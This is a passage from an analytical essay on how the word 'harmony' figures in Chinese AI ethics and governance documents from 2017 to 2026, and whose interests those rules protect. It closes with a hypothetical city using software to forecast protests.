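Within China, harmony survived as one word in a statement of purpose. Ten government departments issued the trial Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services on 20 March 2026, and the industry ministry announced them on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Although Xinhua calls them a "guideline", the Measures require universities, companies, hospitals and research institutes that carry out AI research and development to set up ethics committees. People who break the rules face penalties under existing laws on data, cybersecurity, personal information and scientific research.

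Under Article 1, the Measures are meant to promote "fairness, justice, harmony, security and responsible innovation". The first four match the aims in Article 1 of the 2021 Norms word for word. The departments probably carried the list over, and it's hard to tell whether anyone considered harmony separately. The word doesn't appear again in the Measures, including in the seven ethical principles in Article 3.

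More important for a developer is Article 15, which sets out what an ethics committee should focus on when it reviews a project. Reviewers look at six areas:

- human well-being, including whether the project has scientific and social value and whether its benefits justify its risks
- fairness and justice, including the choice of training data and measures against bias
- controllability and trustworthiness, including whether users can control and intervene in the system
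- transparency and explainability
- traceable responsibility, for example through logs
- privacy

Under the ordinary procedure, at least five committee members meet to discuss the project. The committee normally has 30 days to approve it, send it back for changes or reject it. A project could fail because its logs are inadequate, but it's hard to see how it could fail for lack of harmony. Article 15 lists only the main points of attention, though, so a committee could presumably raise others.

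The Committee put human-machine harmony under human welfare in 2021, but the Measures keep that heading, as the well-being criterion, without the phrase. Some of what harmony might have covered now falls under other headings. Under fairness, reviewers check for measures against "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨), which describes the delivery software in Zeng's slides well. The departments had a more specific term than harmony for that case, though the Measures apply to research and development and so may not cover a platform's everyday management of its riders.

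The table follows the wording from 2017 to 2026.

| Document | Phrase | Position | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Plan | No 和谐; "human-machine collaboration" (人机协同) and "social stability" (社会稳定) | Collaboration throughout; stability in the opening part | Binds government bodies; not a statute |
| 2019 Principles | "Harmony and friendliness" (和谐友好); "human-machine harmony" (人机和谐) | Title of the first principle; middle of its text | Not binding |
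| 2021 Norms | "Harmony" (和谐); "human-machine harmony and friendliness" (人机和谐友好) | One of four aims in Article 1; under human welfare in Article 3 | Not binding |
| Shenzhen regulation, 2022 | "Harmony and friendliness" (和谐友好) | First of eight principles in Article 63 | Binding local law |
| 2023 Initiative | No 和谐; "people-centered" (以人为本) | Label of the first point | Proposal to other states |
| 2026 Measures | "Harmony" (和谐) | One of five aims in Article 1; not among the principles or review criteria | Binding trial rules, with penalties under other laws |
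| Chair's statement, 2026 | No 和谐; "people-centered" (以人为本) | First of four principles | Not binding |

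## Whose harmony do the documents protect?

The Committee's phrase concerns people and machines, but the clauses around it also mention humanity, rights, the public interest and security. The documents could therefore be protecting any of four things: people in their dealings with machines, humanity as a whole, individuals with rights against companies and officials, or a social order whose terms the state sets. Often a rule protects all four, as a ban on phone scams that use cloned voices does, but the choice matters when protecting one harms another.

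### People who deal with machines

This answer has the most direct support, because "human-machine" is the only description the Committee ever attached to harmony. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, read the 2019 phrase literally and called the vision "unique in its holistic approach" to the way humans and AI shape each other. Committee member Zeng Yi went further in a separate set of Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, offering machines consideration that the Committee did not. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), these principles seek harmony through mutual respect, empathy and altruism, and include the idea that AI should have privacy.

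The "person" in 人机 could be anyone near a machine, and these people may want different things. A police officer may find a camera network pleasant to use while the people walking past it hate it. The Committee didn't say which of them has to be in harmony with the system. In 2021, it added the rights to refuse an AI service and to switch a system off. These rights help people who use a machine but do little for people it is used on.

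### Humanity as a whole

The 2019 goal of humanity's "common well-being" is the best evidence for this answer, and it covers harms that the other evidence doesn't. Suppose a company sells a system that serves its Chinese customers well but makes fraud easier in other countries. The customers have no complaints and public order in China is undisturbed, but the system still doesn't meet the goal of common well-being.

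Humanity can't represent itself, so someone has to speak for it. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, argues that Chinese debate frames ethical questions about algorithms around the collective, and that the party-state claims to be the collective's only legitimate representative. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of national frameworks, also finds that Chinese AI ethics puts collective well-being ahead of individual autonomy. But it cites a 2022 Chinese position paper that combines the common interests of humanity with human dignity, so the individual still has some place. If the state decides what humanity's interest is, though, protecting harmony for humanity becomes the same as protecting social order.

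### Individuals with rights

Article 7 of the 2021 Norms, issued by the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, requires those who manage AI to define the limits of their power and the procedures for using it. They must also fully respect and protect people's privacy, freedom, dignity and security. The article forbids improper uses of power (禁止权力不当行使) that infringe the lawful rights and interests of people and organisations. This prohibition protects individuals more strongly than any other sentence in the documents, because it is aimed at officials as well as companies.

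Article 7 has two weak points. The Committee didn't define the "lawful" rights it protected or the "improper" uses of power it banned, so an official acting under a broad security law can argue that the article doesn't apply. The article also belongs to the chapter on management, which Article 2 defines as planning, making rules, allocating resources and supervising. Buying and operating AI counts as "use", which has its own chapter. A police force could therefore argue that Article 7 doesn't cover it because it merely uses a system, although whoever decided to fund the system was surely managing AI.

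Events outside the documents suggest that individuals do better against companies than against the state. MERICS reports that in 2019 a visitor sued a Hangzhou wildlife park that had introduced facial recognition at its entrance. The visitor won, and lawmakers and regulators later tightened the rules on biometric data. But MERICS also found that data protection rules left the government almost free to collect personal data for policing. It expected the privacy law China was then about to finish to change little, since officials could always invoke national security or the public interest.

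### A social order on the state's terms

Article 20 of the Norms strictly prohibits (严禁) using AI in ways that endanger national security, public security or production safety, or that harm the public interest. Article 7 uses the plainer 禁止 ("prohibit"). This stronger wording in Article 20 and the priority Article 3 gives to the public interest are good evidence that the Committee cared about order. The state decides what counts as a threat to national security, and the Norms don't limit that decision.

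MERICS finds the same concern in the 2019 text. It takes "societal security" to imply maintaining stability by placing collective well-being, as the Party defines it, above individual freedoms.

However, Article 20 restricts people who use AI and doesn't authorise officials to use it against anyone. "Production safety" mostly means preventing industrial accidents, so the list isn't purely political, and many democracies also ban using technology to endanger the public. The Committee also didn't connect any of this with harmony.

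Stability may not be the state's main aim for AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union*, Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021) asked whom each side's policies are meant to benefit. They characterise China's strategy by its focus on innovation and, more recently, on "common prosperity", the Party's slogan for sharing wealth more evenly, while for the EU they emphasise the protection of fundamental rights. A government with China's priorities could neglect individuals without intending to censor them.

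### Is harmony a cover for suppressing dissent?

It is reasonable to suspect that the harmony in these documents protects the regime. Internet users were already using "harmonize" to mean "censor", and the State Council had called AI "irreplaceable" for maintaining social stability. MERICS describes harmony as part of a political project aimed at "optimizing social governance to ensure regime stability". It also suggests that human-machine harmony, read alongside the 2017 Plan's call for "public opinion guidance", may indicate an intention to prepare society for more monitoring by AI, in which case people would be adjusting to the machines.

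The 2017 passage supports only part of this. In the translation by Creemers and colleagues, "public opinion guidance" comes at the very end of the plan, in a paragraph about publicising progress in AI and responding to the challenges it brings. The State Council wanted the public to support AI, which could include accepting surveillance. But the paragraph doesn't mention monitoring, so MERICS's "may" is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows.

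Vague drafting is another reason for suspicion. Kaushik (2021), in *AI Ethics*, quotes the norm on harmony between people and machines and adds "Whatever that means". Kaushik also contrasts the Norms with China's use of facial recognition to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Some of Kaushik's complaints about the drafting seem to come from a poor translation. One phrase Kaushik finds incomprehensible tells managers to "rush for quick success", while the Chinese tells them not to. But the complaint about harmony also applies to the Chinese text, which doesn't define the term.

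The lack of independent enforcement proves little by itself, because it isn't unique to China. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) found that Chinese principles lacked legal force "like the AI ethics/governance guidelines elsewhere". MERICS agrees that principle and practice differ in other countries too, but considers the gap particularly wide in China because the Party relies on AI for its own programme of control. Weak enforcement is a bigger problem there because the body that sponsors the principles also runs the surveillance.

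However, no clause in these texts equates harmony with silence or directs anyone to remove a post for its sake. Scholars also disagree about whether the underlying ideal is hostile to conflict. Fung and Etienne (2022), in *Confucius, cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, treat harmony as a Confucian ideal of balance that avoids conflict. They see the Principles more as guidance for developers than as a step towards regulation, and warn that similar words in Chinese and European guidelines can hide different norms. An engineering ethics textbook cited in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* puts it more bluntly, listing "harmony precedes conflict" and "the group precedes the individual" as Chinese characteristics.

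Defenders of harmony as ordered disagreement would reply that this confuses harmony with mere quiet. They could cite Zeng's motto about being in harmony yet different, or the old story of the minister who tells a duke what is wrong with his plan. *Flames* (2023), a test of how well language models follow Chinese values, defines harmony partly as "tolerance, respect, and empathy towards others". It also warns against mistaking *zhongyong*, the Confucian doctrine of the mean, for simple compromise. But even this sympathetic account calls harmony a basic principle of social governance. The defence works for the philosophical idea, but it can't establish that an official who reads the Principles will have that idea in mind.

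China's AI ethics policy was the work of several people with more than one motive. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) traces it to a fairly stable group from government, universities and companies, led by government actors. MERICS, the sharpest critic here, accepts that genuine ethical concern coexists with mass surveillance. The drafters could therefore have meant something decent by harmony while having no say over how the police use AI.

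### Where the duty to control content comes from

Censors also have little need of the first principle, because other rules restrict content explicitly. The main rules for chatbots and image generators are the interim measures that seven government bodies issued in July 2023, in force since 15 August of that year. Article 4 in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to uphold the core socialist values. The Chinese text continues with 不得生成 ("must not generate") and a list of banned content. The list includes content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information.

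A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report to the authorities. Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. Article 4 also requires providers to prevent discrimination and respect privacy, but Zou and Zhang identify the safety and security of information content as a particular concern of the measures. CSET likewise says, in the introduction to its translation of *Cybersecurity Technology*, a draft national standard for these services, that the draft focuses mainly on content the Party finds objectionable. Its examples range from pornography and bullying to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

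Harmony enters these rules indirectly, as one of the twelve core socialist values. In practice, though, a chatbot refuses to write an essay against one-party rule because of the list of banned content. The measures came after the Principles and the Norms, so they can't show what the Committee intended, but they do show that when officials wanted to control content, they wrote explicit rules with penalties. The measures cover only services that generate content for the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to tools that a government office uses internally, including for surveillance.

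The 2026 Measures, which govern ethics review during research and development, come closer to the question of dissent. The annex in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes an unofficial translation, lists three kinds of project that need a second review by outside experts:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
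- models, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion or guide "social consciousness" (社会意识)
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health

The developer's own ethics committee reviews the project first. Local or central authorities then organise experts, who respond within 30 days. The developer's committee makes the final decision based on their opinion, and must check the project again at least every six months or so, instead of every twelve. According to the industry ministry's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), an official explanation of the Measures, a project can skip the expert stage if it already needs registration or approval under the rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and those rules make ethics a condition. Geopolitechs traces the category of opinion-mobilising systems to general ethics rules of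 2023.

The wording of this review would let it protect the public from a company that manipulates what people believe or, equally, the government from a company that helps people organise. Officials would worry for either reason about a video app that can bring thousands of angry customers onto the street. CSET leans towards the political explanation in its introduction to the earlier draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. It describes the review as a check that technology doesn't endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". The articles themselves use the less pointed phrase "public order", alongside human dignity and health. But the authorities organise the expert group, and a company would struggle to get approval for a system they regarded as a political threat.

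### A city that forecasts protests

In a hypothetical city, residents object to a planned waste incinerator. The city buys software that scans public social media posts, flags their authors and forecasts protests. The software predicts a gathering on Saturday and gives the police a list of forty accounts.

| Document | Best clause for the city | Best clause for the authors | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
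| 2017 Plan | AI should track "group cognition" and help maintain social stability | Tougher action against data abuse and violations of privacy | Higher levels of government |
| 2019 Principles | Societal security is a premise of AI development | People have a right to know and choose how others use their data | Nobody named |
| 2021 Norms | The public interest has priority (Article 3) | Officials must not use power improperly against people's rights (Article 7) | The Committee interprets, but can't enforce |

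The city has the better case under the 2017 Plan, which also calls for monitoring and early-warning systems for public safety. The privacy clause offers less protection than it seems to, because it comes in a sentence about self-discipline in the AI industry and so applies more to the software company than to the police. The goal is still current, since the State Council's 2025 opinions on "AI Plus" call for AI's role in public governance to grow markedly by 2027. However, the 2017 Plan also calls for "accurate forecasting of public demands" and better communication between government and public. Those aims would justify reading the posts to learn what people dislike about the incinerator, as the minister in the old story would have advised, but that doesn't require a list of names.

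The two sides are more evenly matched under the 2019 Principles. The city would argue that a protest threatens societal security. The people who wrote the posts could answer that an objection to an incinerator threatens nobody, and that respect for people's rights and interests is a premise in the same clause. On privacy, the city would point out that the posts were public and that the Committee opposed only "illegal" collection of data. But in New America's translation, the fourth principle also requires boundaries for storing, processing and using personal information, and someone who publishes a complaint hasn't agreed to appear on a police list. The city can't use human-machine harmony to support its case, and the people who wrote the posts can make little use of it, since they may never learn that the machine exists.

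The 2021 Norms support the people who wrote the posts better than the other documents do. Article 7 protects their freedom as well as their privacy. Under Article 18, users of AI should assess a product before using it and consider the lawful rights of everyone affected. The city might cite Article 20, which forbids using AI to endanger public security, but the writers didn't need AI to write their posts. They could even cite Article 20 against the city, because it also bans the use of AI products that violate laws or ethics. The city would be safer arguing that the public interest takes priority, but it would then be claiming to know what the public interest is.

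In practice the city would decide first, probably without telling the authors. The Committee could say that Article 7 forbids the list, but couldn't make the police delete it. The expert review of 2026 probably wouldn't apply, since the software analyses public opinion but doesn't mobilise it. An ordinary ethics review might apply, because the Measures cover development work that poses risks to human dignity or public order. In that case, an ethics committee at the company that hopes to sell the software would be the first body with a duty to ask whether it should exist.
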